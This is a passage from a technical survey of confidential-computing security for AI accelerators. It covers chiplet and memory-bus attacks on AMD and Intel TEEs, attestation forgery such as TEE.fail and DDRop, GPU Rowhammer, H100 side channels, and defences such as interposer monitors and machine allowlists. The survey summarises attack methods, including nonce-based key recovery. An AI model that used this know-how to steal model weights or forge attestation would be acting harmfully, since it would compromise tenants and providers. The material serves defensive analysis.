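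### What the results mean for accelerators

Any of these attacks can expose a tenant's model weights even if the GPU has no fault and its attestation report is accurate. A hypervisor that can read the CVM's memory can copy the decrypted weights and the keys for the link to the GPU.

Binding the CPU's report to a particular GPU with the hash R does not help if the attacker can forge measurements, because the tenant relies on approved software to compute R. With Fabricked, a malicious virtual machine can present the approved measurement while setting R to any value. The tenant's key server would accept both reports and release the decryption key.

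No published experiment has shown a comparable attack on an accelerator package. All four experiments used EPYC server processors, and XCA says its researchers have not studied what Staleus can do beyond SEV-SNP. AMD's bulletin on BreakFAST lists the MI300A, an accelerator that combines CPU and GPU chiplets, only for an unrelated flaw in how the processor limits speculative execution. AMD says it may omit products it believes are unaffected, so the MI300A's absence from the BreakFAST entries is weak evidence that it is safe from that attack.

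AMD's GPUs are still worth checking for a similar weakness because, as Schlüter and Shinde point out, they also use Infinity Fabric. The researchers found the setting behind Staleus by reading register definitions for AMD's 2017 Vega graphics chips in the Linux source code. The registers were at different locations on the CPU, but their functions were similar enough to guide the search. This shows that the two product lines share parts of their design, but not that a host can change the same settings on an MI300X or that changing them would expose anything.

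A routing attack on an accelerator would require that its security processor keep critical data outside its own internal memory, that routes determine where that data goes, and that a less trusted party be able to change those routes. Changing the routes may be harder on a GPU than on a server, because a server's boot firmware includes code from the motherboard maker, while a GPU's vendor can write and sign all the firmware that sets up its fabric. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers. An outside tester could check whether any of the registers the host can still access affect routing or coherence.

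### When the chiplet itself is hostile

In the AMD attacks, the dies work as designed, but the software misconfigures them. A malicious chiplet could do harm even if every route is correct, because it can send requests that a die working as designed would never send.

Shared memory gives it an opening. Suppose chiplet A has a block of model weights in its cache, and a hostile chiplet B wants to alter them. In a typical coherence protocol:

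1. B asks for exclusive ownership of the block, as a core does before writing to it.
2. The protocol tells A to give up its copy.
3. B changes the data.
4. A asks for the block again and receives the altered weights.

Each message is valid under the protocol. Operating system permissions do not stop B, because the requesting core normally checks them before sending a request, and B can skip the check. Encrypting the link between the two chiplets would not help either, because B is a legitimate endpoint of that link.

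Williams and colleagues, whose review covers these attacks, describe a defence that puts the checks in the interposer. An ordinary interposer contains only wires, but an active interposer also contains transistors, so it can inspect the messages that cross it and act as the root of trust for the package. Transaction monitors in the interposer compare each read or write with a list of permissions, and coherence checkers look for coherence messages that a chiplet has no right to send. In the example, a coherence checker could refuse B's request for ownership in step 1.

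The permissions use a base address and a mask. A request matches a rule if its address, after the monitor clears every bit that is 0 in the mask, equals the base. Take a rule that lets chiplet B read from base 80000000 with mask FFFF0000, in hexadecimal:

| Request from B | Address after masking | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read 80001234 | 80000000 | Allow |
| Write 80001234 | 80000000 | Refuse, because the rule permits only reading |
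| Read 80010000 | 80010000 | Refuse, because the address is outside the range |

The rule covers 64 kilobytes. If the mask is programmed as FFFE0000, with one bit wrong, the rule covers 128 kilobytes and the third request succeeds. The monitors therefore need the same protection as AMD's routes. If untrusted boot firmware could write the rules, an attacker could change them instead of having to defeat the monitor.

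The monitor must also identify the sender by the physical connection on which a request arrives. If it relied on a name in the message, one sender could claim to be another.

An interposer can check traffic wherever it passes from one chiplet to another, which a single security chiplet cannot do. Williams and colleagues report a performance loss of about 4 per cent in an evaluation with 64 cores. Many buyers would accept that loss, but an accelerator moves far more data. One that reads memory at 5 terabytes per second in 64-byte blocks makes about 78 billion requests per second. The interposer's monitors would have to check every request, and the 64-core result does not show whether they could do so without becoming a bottleneck.

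### Trusting the factory that makes the interposer

The defence assumes that the interposer comes from a trusted factory. This is a strong assumption, because a hostile interposer could do more harm than any hostile chiplet. It could read and alter traffic between all the dies, and its own security checks could be made to allow this.

Assuming that the interposer can be trusted is most reasonable when it is easier to obtain safely than the chiplets. A monitoring circuit is much simpler than an AI processor and does not need the most advanced manufacturing process, so a government or large cloud company could buy compute chiplets on the open market and have a factory it trusts make the interposer. It would also have to control assembly, or somebody could substitute a different interposer at the packaging plant.

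Assuming a trusted interposer helps much less in today's packages, where one manufacturer usually makes nearly all the chiplets. A buyer who trusts that manufacturer to make the interposer has little reason to distrust its compute dies, and a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer can't rely on its interposer either. The defence is useful when a package has parts from several suppliers and none of them makes the interposer.

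Monitors in the interposer could miss some traffic, depending on the package's layout. In AMD's MI300X, for example, traffic between a compute chiplet and the input/output die directly below it would not have to cross the interposer. It would be better to put the checks in the input/output dies, but then the buyer has to trust whoever makes those dies.

### Lock, read back and measure

A designer can prevent much of this without an active interposer by treating the routes as part of the root of trust. The security processor should finish the following steps before it writes anything that depends on the routes:

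1. **Lock the settings.** The security processor should set the lock itself, or at least confirm that it is on. It should not depend on boot firmware to request it, as AMD's processors did before the Fabricked fix. The lock has to cover the addresses of on-chip control units and the coherence settings as well as the routes, because BreakFAST and Staleus used those.
2. **Read the settings back.** After locking them, the security processor should read the registers and rebuild its map of memory and devices. A lock alone would preserve a bad route that the boot firmware had set earlier. Writing a test value to memory and reading it back is not enough, because Mior's graphics card could return the expected value. The security processor has to read the routing registers themselves, over a path that the host cannot redirect.
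3. **Measure the result.** The attestation report should include the settings, or a signed statement that they passed the checks, so that a tenant can refuse a machine that skipped them.

Measuring routes is harder on a server than on an accelerator. A server's routes depend on its motherboard and attached devices, so one hash cannot cover every acceptable server. A server could instead report that the locks are on and that no device range overlaps protected memory. An accelerator's maker knows in advance how it has connected the dies in each package, so it could publish reference values for the routes. It would need extra values for packages with disabled parts, as NVIDIA found when repairs to faulty memory channels changed the measurements of some Hopper GPUs.

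If any of these checks fails, the security processor should refuse to start confidential mode. If the routes legitimately need to change later, the machine should end its confidential sessions, erase their keys and repeat all three steps before accepting new sessions.

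## Testing what a running accelerator leaves exposed

After a correct boot and a valid attestation report, the host still carries every message between the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and the GPU and can read some of the GPU's registers. Gu and colleagues tested how much information this exposes on an H100.

Their server had two 84-core AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP turned on and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a CVM. The modified drivers they had used to trace the boot sequence also logged later exchanges with the GPU. NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed, so they recorded its encryption calls by supplying an altered copy of OpenSSL, the library it uses. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, where a hostile operator would see it. They could not look inside the GPU, so they inferred what it did from the traffic and NVIDIA's patents. The GPU's video BIOS was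 version 96.00.61.00.01, older than the minimum in NVIDIA's later release notes, so newer firmware may behave differently.

### Registers the host can still read

Gu and colleagues tested how much the GPU's firewall blocks by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte control register window, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and again with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
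|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 positions) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of scanned positions that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This count is more informative than the claim Gu and colleagues make in their conference slides, that the firewall hides 99.78 per cent of the control registers. Their claim overstates what the scan measured, because most positions had returned an error even with the mode off and may not correspond to a usable register.

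The scan measures exposure but does not prove a vulnerability. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, and NVIDIA does not publish what most of them do. One of the 1,042 positions might hold a fixed model number and another a counter that changes with the tenant's work. A zero could come from the firewall, an unused position or a register that happens to contain zero. The scan only read registers, so it does not show which ones the host can change.

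Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them. Even without that explanation, a tester could repeat the scan during different workloads to see which values change with the tenant's activity.

### Six paths between the CVM and the GPU

Software in the CVM places encrypted data in the staging buffer. It also has to tell the GPU where the data is and when to start, and the GPU has to signal when it has finished. Gu and colleagues found six data paths, and some of this coordination was unprotected on several of them.

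| Path | Encrypted | Signed but readable | Unprotected | What an operator could infer or disturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Commands and replies | None found | Queue addresses, positions and message headers | Infer some command types; perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Data in both directions | None found | Timing | Tell large transfers from small ones |
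| Memory faults | Fault records | A validity flag | Position of the newest record | Count faults |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands after setup, and their completion signals | Setup commands | Queue positions and completion signals during setup | Watch the setup and perhaps disrupt it |
| Memory erasure | Nothing | Commands to erase | Completion signals | See what the GPU is erasing; falsify the signal that it has finished |
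| CUDA (inferred) | Probably weights, prompts, programs and launch settings | Possibly some commands | Unknown | Unknown |

The GSP's command queue leaked the most information. Each message has a plaintext header with a sequence number and the number of queue slots it fills. If a message fills more than one slot, an observer can infer its command type with high accuracy. The host can also change the markers that show which message comes next. Changing them might make the GPU skip or repeat a command. Gu and colleagues observed the plaintext fields directly, but they did not report using the markers to change the GPU's behaviour.

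The timing of the GSP's memory transfers leaked information about their size. Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 transfers over the life of one CVM, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. These are the driver's own transfers, so their sizes probably reveal little about the tenant's model. The leak from memory faults is also minor. The host can count faults because the register window shows the position of the newest fault record, but faults are rare.

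Unified virtual memory gives the CPU and GPU one shared address space. To set it up, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2, the GPU's security processor. The host could try to change the queue to point SEC2 to different commands, but SEC2 should reject any with invalid signatures. After setup, the commands contain memory addresses, and the driver encrypts them.

SEC2 also erases GPU memory that the tenant no longer needs. It can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so the signal it sends when an erasure is complete is unprotected. A false signal might lead the driver to reuse memory that still holds old data. This would not necessarily expose the data to the next tenant, because the GPU wipes its memory again at reset.

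Gu and colleagues could examine CUDA less than any other path, although it carries the tenant's weights, prompts and programs. They observed the CUDA driver requesting keys for SEC2 and for the copy engines, which move bulk data. They call the rest of their account of CUDA "reasoned speculation". They expect the copy engines to receive weights and program code in encrypted form, and SEC2 to fetch and decrypt the smaller settings that launch each program. The Blackwell benchmark supports their expectation about bulk data but does not show how CUDA protects launch settings or its command queues.

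Gu and colleagues conclude that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They recommend encrypting the queue information and making the timing less revealing. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security response team, but NVIDIA does not appear to have published a reply.

### Timing channels between tenants

Encryption hides what a message contains, but an observer may still learn something from when it is sent and how long it takes. Before confidential computing reached GPUs, researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. Gu and colleagues expect encryption to make this harder. Other attacks use the GPU's caches and usually require the attacker to share the GPU with the victim. In the configuration Gu and colleagues tested, one confidential virtual machine (CVM) had the whole GPU, so an attacker would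 first have to break into that CVM.

Tenants with separate GPUs can still compete for the rest of the machine. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel in which the timing depends on a workload's memory footprint. Earlier researchers used congestion on the PCIe link in a similar way. Such attacks do not need to break encryption. Tenants also cannot detect the risk from a GPU's attestation report, which describes the GPU and not who else is using the server. A tenant with especially sensitive work can avoid sharing with other tenants by renting the whole machine, though the operator could still measure the timing.

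### Plaintext in the GPU's own memory

The H100 keeps weights unencrypted in its memory for speed, so their protection depends on access control and the sealed package. Most of the memory belongs to a protected region that the firewall hides from the host. Once one of the GPU's processing units uses this region, the GPU blocks that unit from all other memory, so a program cannot simply write the weights somewhere the host can read them.

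Sources disagree about whether Blackwell changed this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 adds memory encryption, but could not test this because no cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode. The introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but the benchmark measured speed and did not examine the memory's contents. A tenant who needs memory encryption should confirm it with NVIDIA.

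### Flipping bits without writing to them

A Rowhammer attack can change data in memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. Memory cells store bits as electric charge in closely packed rows, and reading one row very often can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Access control does not prevent this, because the attacker never writes to the rows that change.

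*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA responded that July by pointing to error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory controller repair small errors. ECC stopped the attacks known at the time, which caused few flips.

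*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 73,000 to 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 to 758 in earlier attacks on the A6000. The paper found that the memory's built-in defence against Rowhammer acted much less often than previous researchers had assumed, so an attacker could hammer the rows next to the target more intensely.

At that rate, several flips sometimes land in the same 16 bytes, the unit that this ECC protects. The ECC corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Three flips can look the same as a single error, in which case the ECC changes the wrong bit and leaves the data corrupted without a warning.

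With ECC on, Lin and colleagues produced 94 errors on the A6000 that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it silently made worse. The silent error let an ordinary program take full control of the host, even with the IOMMU restricting which memory the GPU could reach. Some of the detected errors were also exploitable if the host's IOMMU was off, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one, which was long enough to take over the host. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

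These results depend heavily on the hardware:

| GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Many flips; attack succeeded with ECC on |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 | GDDR6 | Many flips with ECC off; not tested with it on |
| A10, L4, L40 and several RTX Ada cards | GDDR6 | No flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips in *GPUHammer*; not tested in *GPUThor* |
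| H100 or Blackwell in confidential mode | HBM3 or HBM3e | Not tested in either study |

Three of the four workstation cards were in a cloud that did not let the researchers turn ECC on, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* was wrong to report that the attack defeated ECC on all four. The article also raises the question of whether the A100 is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues say only that the A100's ECC has the same basic limit, so it could miss three flips if they occurred in the wrong place. Nobody in these two studies caused any flips on an A100.

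Server GPU memory may still be vulnerable, even though the tests produced no flips in it. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) found flips in HBM2 chips tested outside a GPU, including some that this type of ECC would not detect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the other GPUs they tested may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might defeat.

The A6000 predates NVIDIA's confidential mode, which would change who could attempt the attack. Rowhammer requires running programs on the GPU, so the attacker would probably have to be someone whose code the tenant runs, such as one of the tenant's customers. If bit flips occurred in an H100's memory, link encryption would not reveal them, because the data there has already been decrypted. The damage to the CVM might be smaller than in the A6000 attack, as long as the GPU uses staging buffers instead of directly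 accessing the CVM's private memory.

NVIDIA issued new guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network of shared computers for research, NVIDIA recommends using ECC together with an IOMMU and choosing data-centre GPUs where security matters more. It also advises watching the ECC error counts, since a sudden rise can reveal an attack. Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors largely stopped rising after a few thousand, so a steady count does not always mean that there is no attack.

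### Attesting what a program does

Boot measurements would not reveal a Rowhammer attack or an attacker exploiting a bug in the tenant's own software. Control-flow attestation addresses such software exploits by recording the route a program takes through its code. A verifier then compares the record with a map of the program's intended routes.

Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, extended this method to programs that use both a CPU and a GPU. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA. They consider five kinds of attack, none of which changes the GPU's firmware:

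| Attack | Would a hash of the GPU program reveal it? | Evidence that WarpGuard detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack the CPU program | No | The prototype records the route but does not check it |
| Hijack the GPU program | No | Detected in an experiment |
| Alter the GPU program before it loads | Yes | Argued from the design |
| Run a different approved GPU program | Only if the verifier knows which one to expect | Argued from the design |
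| Change how many threads run the program | No | Argued from the design |

A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard makes one record per warp instead of one per thread, which cuts the number of records by a factor of up to 32. It also records which GPU program the CPU launched, from which point in the CPU's code, and with how many threads.

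In the experiment, Lindenmeier and colleagues used a known type of bug to overwrite a return address in GPU memory. The program was supposed to add 1 to a value, but the attack diverted it to a function that added 10. A hash taken when the program loaded would not have revealed the attack, because the program's code never changed. WarpGuard detected the jump between two functions that had no permitted connection.

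The evidence for the other attacks is weaker. The prototype prints a list of the GPU programs that ran, and a person has to compare it with what should have run. The prototype's check for altered programs may also miss some changes. The paper says that its hash covers every byte of the program, but describes an implementation that hashes only each instruction's position and operation. If that description is accurate, an attacker could change a constant without changing the hash.

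WarpGuard slows AI models substantially. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, it cut the throughput of eight models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9 when it recorded only entries to functions, and by a factor of 15.5 to 120 when it recorded every block of code. Most of the slowdown in the paper's other benchmarks came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware support could therefore reduce it, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no public feature for this. The researchers expect their software to work on server GPUs but did not test one. Even the smallest of these slowdowns would nearly double the number of GPUs a service needs.

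WarpGuard trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, which is reasonable inside a CVM if the tenant has verified both through the CPU's attestation. A harder problem is that its records stay in GPU memory until the CPU collects them, so a hijacked program might erase them first. It also cannot check programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch generate at run time, because no map of them exists in advance. It checks only the path a program takes through its code, so it would miss a flipped bit in a model's weights if that path stayed normal.

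## Judging resistance to someone who holds the hardware

A tenant can check every attestation report correctly and still lose a model to someone who opens the server. The difficulty of the attack depends on which part the attacker has to reach. Memory modules sit in sockets, so fitting a device between a module and its socket takes minutes. Disturbing the power supply or clock of a security processor requires work on the circuit board around it, and reading the silicon requires taking the chip to a laboratory.

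| What the attacker reaches | Equipment | Cost | Time with the hardware | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CPU's memory bus | Hobbyist electronics, sometimes with a second-hand signal recorder | About $10 to $1,000 | Minutes to 45 minutes | Secrecy of the tenant's memory; truth of the CPU's attestation report |
| Power supply or clock of a security processor | Electronics bench | Not established for a current server GPU | Not established for a current server GPU | Firmware checks and debug locks; on older AMD CPUs, secrecy of attestation keys |
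| The silicon | Chip-analysis laboratory | Laboratory time and at least one chip | Days, for a small microcontroller | Secrecy of stored keys |

The cheapest attacks reach the CPU's memory but not the GPU's, which is sealed inside the package and has no socket where an attacker could insert a device. These attacks still threaten a model, because its weights and decryption key are in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) in the CPU's memory before the weights reach the GPU.

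### Two properties that server memory lacks

Server CPUs mix the address into the calculation when they encrypt memory, so equal values at different addresses produce different ciphertext. The encryption is still deterministic, because the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

Suppose a CVM repeatedly writes an answer, yes or no, to one address:

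| Write | Value | Ciphertext on a current server | Ciphertext if each write also had a version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 7F2A | 7F2A |
| 2 | yes | C391 | 08D4 |
| 3 | no | 7F2A | E65B |

Someone watching the memory bus can see, without knowing the key, that the third answer equals the first. If they learn the first answer another way, they also know the third.

The other missing property is freshness. Suppose the CVM stores the number of times a customer may still run a model, and an attacker can make a write disappear:

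| Event | Correct value | What memory holds |
|---|---|---|
| The CVM writes 5 | 5 | Encrypted 5 |
| The CVM writes 4, but the write never arrives | 4 | Encrypted 5 |
| The CVM reads the number | 4 | Encrypted 5, which decrypts without an error |

The customer gets the extra run back by restoring the old value. Storing an authentication code beside each value would not prevent this, because the old value would still have its own correct code.

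A version number the processor could trust would fix both problems. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, but *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

### Cheaper ways onto the memory bus

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues monitored the bus's unencrypted address lines. They could tell which memory locations a protected program used, but not what it stored there. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues call a vast overestimate in *TEE.fail*.

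In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) describe an attack that costs about $10 and requires one-time physical access to the memory module. It makes two addresses point to the same memory cells. An attacker can then use an address that the processor does not guard to reach a CVM's encrypted data and replace it with an old copy. The attack broke the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's and AMD's server processors now check for duplicate addresses.

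Battering RAM, from the same research group, gets past that check because its memory interposer behaves normally during boot and creates the duplicates later. KU Leuven, the university behind it, puts the cost at under 50 euros. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the problem.

| Attack | Parts | Physical access | Missing property | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
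| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | One visit to the memory module | Freshness | False SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Both | Reading and changing memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Variation in the ciphertext | A key for forging SGX reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Variation in the ciphertext | A key for forging SGX and TDX reports |
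| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Minutes | Freshness | A TDX virtual machine's memory, and a forged measurement |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the times for WireTap and TEE.fail. A press report that Schneier quotes calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. These figures probably don't include preparation, such as working out how the processor spreads addresses across its memory modules.

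WireTap worked on the older DDR4 memory. The researchers used a forged attestation report to join a blockchain's test network and received the secret that its protected machines share. They concluded that such networks should stop accepting unknown machines based on attestation alone.

### How TEE.fail obtained a false GPU guarantee

TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their memory interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. The interposer could monitor only one of a server's memory channels, so they also needed control of the operating system's kernel.

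The main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which is unique to each server. SGX and TDX both depend on this key, which an Intel-signed program running in protected memory uses to certify the attestation key that signs reports.

Signing uses a secret one-time number, k. The program handles k a few digits at a time and reads a different entry of a small table for each group of digits. Because equal data had equal ciphertext, Chuang and colleagues could recognise which entries the program read, and so learned k. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel uses, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where:

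s = (h + r·d) / k

Here h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key, and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to get d = (s·k − h) / r, so one signing operation was enough to reveal the key.

The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the attack did not depend on a missed update. With the key, Chuang and colleagues certified their own attestation key and signed reports without any TEE. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

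They then attacked two applications that relied on dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications in TDX. One was for hosting programming notebooks and the other for using a language model. They supplied the forged CPU report along with an NVIDIA report from a different computer. The applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

| What a tenant assumed | What happened | Cause |
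|---|---|---|
| Only Intel's protected program can use the certification key | The researchers extracted the key | CPU memory encryption |
| A valid TDX report comes from a real CVM | They signed one without a CVM | The stolen CPU key |
| A valid NVIDIA report comes from a genuine GPU | This was true | No failure |
| The GPU in the report belongs to the machine in the CPU report | It was in another computer | No reliable link between the two reports |

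The false CPU report resulted from a failure in the CPU. The borrowed GPU report had a genuine signature from a GPU that had not been broken, and the relay attack succeeded because nothing reliably tied that GPU to the machine.

Repairing only the link would not have stopped an attacker with the stolen key, because they could write any GPU's identity into the CPU report. They could also connect a genuine GPU to an unprotected computer, run the driver outside a CVM, and read the weights before they reached the GPU. This works because NVIDIA's key exchange requires the GPU to prove its identity to the driver, but does not require the driver to prove to the GPU that it is running in a CVM.

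Guarding Intel's key better would not be enough either, because the same method works on a tenant's own secrets. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from a protected program on the Secret blockchain network, then used it to obtain the network's master key without forging a report. They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it does not stop a device on the memory bus from reading ciphertext.

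### Old data that decrypts correctly

In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop, an attack that drops chosen writes to DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe it as the first memory interposer to interfere with DDR5 traffic rather than only observe it. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus, which made them easier to notice. The parts for each device cost $159 when ten are built, excluding labour and research.

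The attacker needs one short visit to install the device, plus control of the server's software. Everything after the visit happens in software, so a technician could install the device and somebody else could use it months later.

On Intel's TDX, the attack targets the tables that record where each CVM's memory is. When the CPU's trusted firmware creates a new table page, it first writes empty entries. If those writes never reach memory, the page keeps what the attacker had left there, and the firmware treats it as genuine entries. The attacker's own CVM can then reach any address in the server's memory, including other tenants' data, and this step worked every time.

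What the attacker can do next depends on TDX's integrity mode. The default is logical integrity. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, also detects changes made with the wrong encryption key.

| Result | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a victim's debug mode and copy its memory | Yes | No |
| Give the attacker's own CVM a false measurement | Yes | Yes |

In the debug attack, the attacker overwrites the victim's settings without knowing the victim's key. The changed data decrypts to random bits, so each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of turning on debug mode, and the attacker needs two attempts on average. Afterwards, the attacker restores the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation status looks unchanged.

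The attacker can forge the measurement in both modes because they are changing a CVM that already belongs to them, under its own key. They start a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor and replace its recorded measurement with that of software the tenant trusts. Intel's firmware then signs a valid report. As with the Fabricked attack on AMD's routing, the signing key never leaves the chip, so there is no stolen key to revoke. But DDRop's forgery works only on a server with the device installed, so an inspection could find the device.

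### Security processors and the silicon itself

Fault injection briefly disturbs a chip's voltage or clock so that the chip skips or miscalculates a step. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) used voltage faults to run their own code on the security processors in the three EPYC generations then available. This let them decrypt a virtual machine's memory and extract the keys that sign attestation reports. They could also derive valid keys for any firmware version, so installing newer firmware would not have made a compromised chip trustworthy again.

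An attacker may no longer need physical access to obtain such keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Zen 3 EPYC (Milan) processors. The attack exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the security processor, then exploits weak access control in the fuse controller to read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. According to the paper, attacks on memory also generally require less of an attacker than fault injection does.

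There is less evidence about accelerators. The voltage faults that restored NVIDIA's GA100 mining card show that at least one data-centre GPU chip was vulnerable to this kind of attack, but that chip had no attestation to defeat. None of these experiments extracted an identity key from a current server GPU, and no such extraction appears to be public. The lack of a public extraction is weak evidence that these GPUs are resistant, because an attacker who can borrow a genuine GPU's report has little reason to extract its key.

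Reading stored data from the silicon itself has worked on a small microcontroller, which is a far easier target than a server GPU.

### The argument over what counts as a failure

Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from their threat models but do not dispute the results. Intel (2025) says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it published this limit in 2021, and it declined to list the flaws in the public CVE catalogue. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

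Intel also knew about the lack of freshness protection before DDRop. In the same 2025 explanation, it thanks two researchers at the security company Fortanix for reporting a possible attack that would use a physical device to replay old data.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to researchers from the Battering RAM team, also rely on the published threat model. But AMD sometimes fixes problems outside that model. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that requires physical access and could let someone run code on the security processor. AMD called it out of scope but still released firmware fixes, starting in December 2025.

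The researchers reply that customers rely on protection from the operator even if the manuals exclude it. Chuang and colleagues accept that Intel and AMD designed these features for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, but object that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting an operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that even a guarded data centre has technicians with access to the racks. Somebody could also fit a device to a server in transit, or a government could compel access.

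*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes a third view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware verification at Google. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to treat the host as fully untrusted, since no security layer is unbreakable. In her view, confidential computing is useful because it makes forcing a provider to hand over customers' data too expensive.

Intel and AMD have consistently treated memory interposer attacks as out of scope, and a customer who read the technical papers would have known the limits. But if a vendor treats an attack as out of scope and can't fix it in firmware, a verifier has no new minimum version to require. A server with a memory interposer can therefore keep the best attestation status, and the tenant cannot write an appraisal policy that rejects it.

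Companies that depended on attestation from strangers' machines have mostly accepted the point. According to the same article, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Flashbots, which develops one of the systems that the TEE.fail researchers attacked, said the attacks fell within its planned threat model and compromised no production system. But it is working on a way to prove that a machine is in an approved data centre.

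### Repairing the memory encryption

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with an update. Customers with recent Xeon processors can turn on cryptographic integrity, which Intel recommends as extra protection against duplicate addresses. This setting is worth having because it also blocks DDRop's attack on a victim's debug mode. However, it does not block the false measurement, so it does not restore trust in a report from an unknown owner.

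A complete fix needs a version number for each block of memory, and an attacker must not be able to restore an old version number along with the old data. One solution is a tree in which each number protects several others below it, with the top kept inside the processor. If memory blocks are 64 bytes and each number protects eight items, 512 megabytes needs 8 levels and a terabyte needs 12. Reading one block could require up to a dozen further checks, although the processor can keep recently used numbers in its cache.

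Those two sizes roughly match Intel's move from 512 megabytes of protected memory on personal computers to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues trace the weaker encryption to this move. They call for more research into encryption that can cover large memories without losing the earlier guarantees.

Another option De Meulemeester and Wilke name is to put memory in the same package as the processor, as server GPUs already do. For CPUs, this would limit how much memory a server could have, and customers could not add more later.

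### Accepting only approved machines

A tenant can also refuse any machine whose owner it does not know. Each server CPU has a unique identifier, and the owner can sign a list of the CPUs it keeps in guarded buildings. A verifier checks the attestation report, then looks for the CPU's identifier on the list.

Suppose an attacker has CPU A at home, and a provider has CPU B in a guarded data centre. The attacker extracts A's certification key and uses it to forge an otherwise valid report. Intel's certificate for that key contains A's identifier, which the attacker cannot change without Intel's signature. The provider's list contains B but not A, so the verifier rejects the report.

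The list fails if anyone extracts B's key. An employee with 15 minutes alone beside the server could take the key, and forged reports from anywhere would then match the list until the provider removed B.

Four methods provide this kind of evidence:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | AMD SEV-SNP | Not intended for other owners |
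| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Does not check the hypervisor |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype, tested on Arm only in emulation |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud company, through a separate security chip or a virtual one | Intel TDX, and others with similar features | Slower, with more components to trust |

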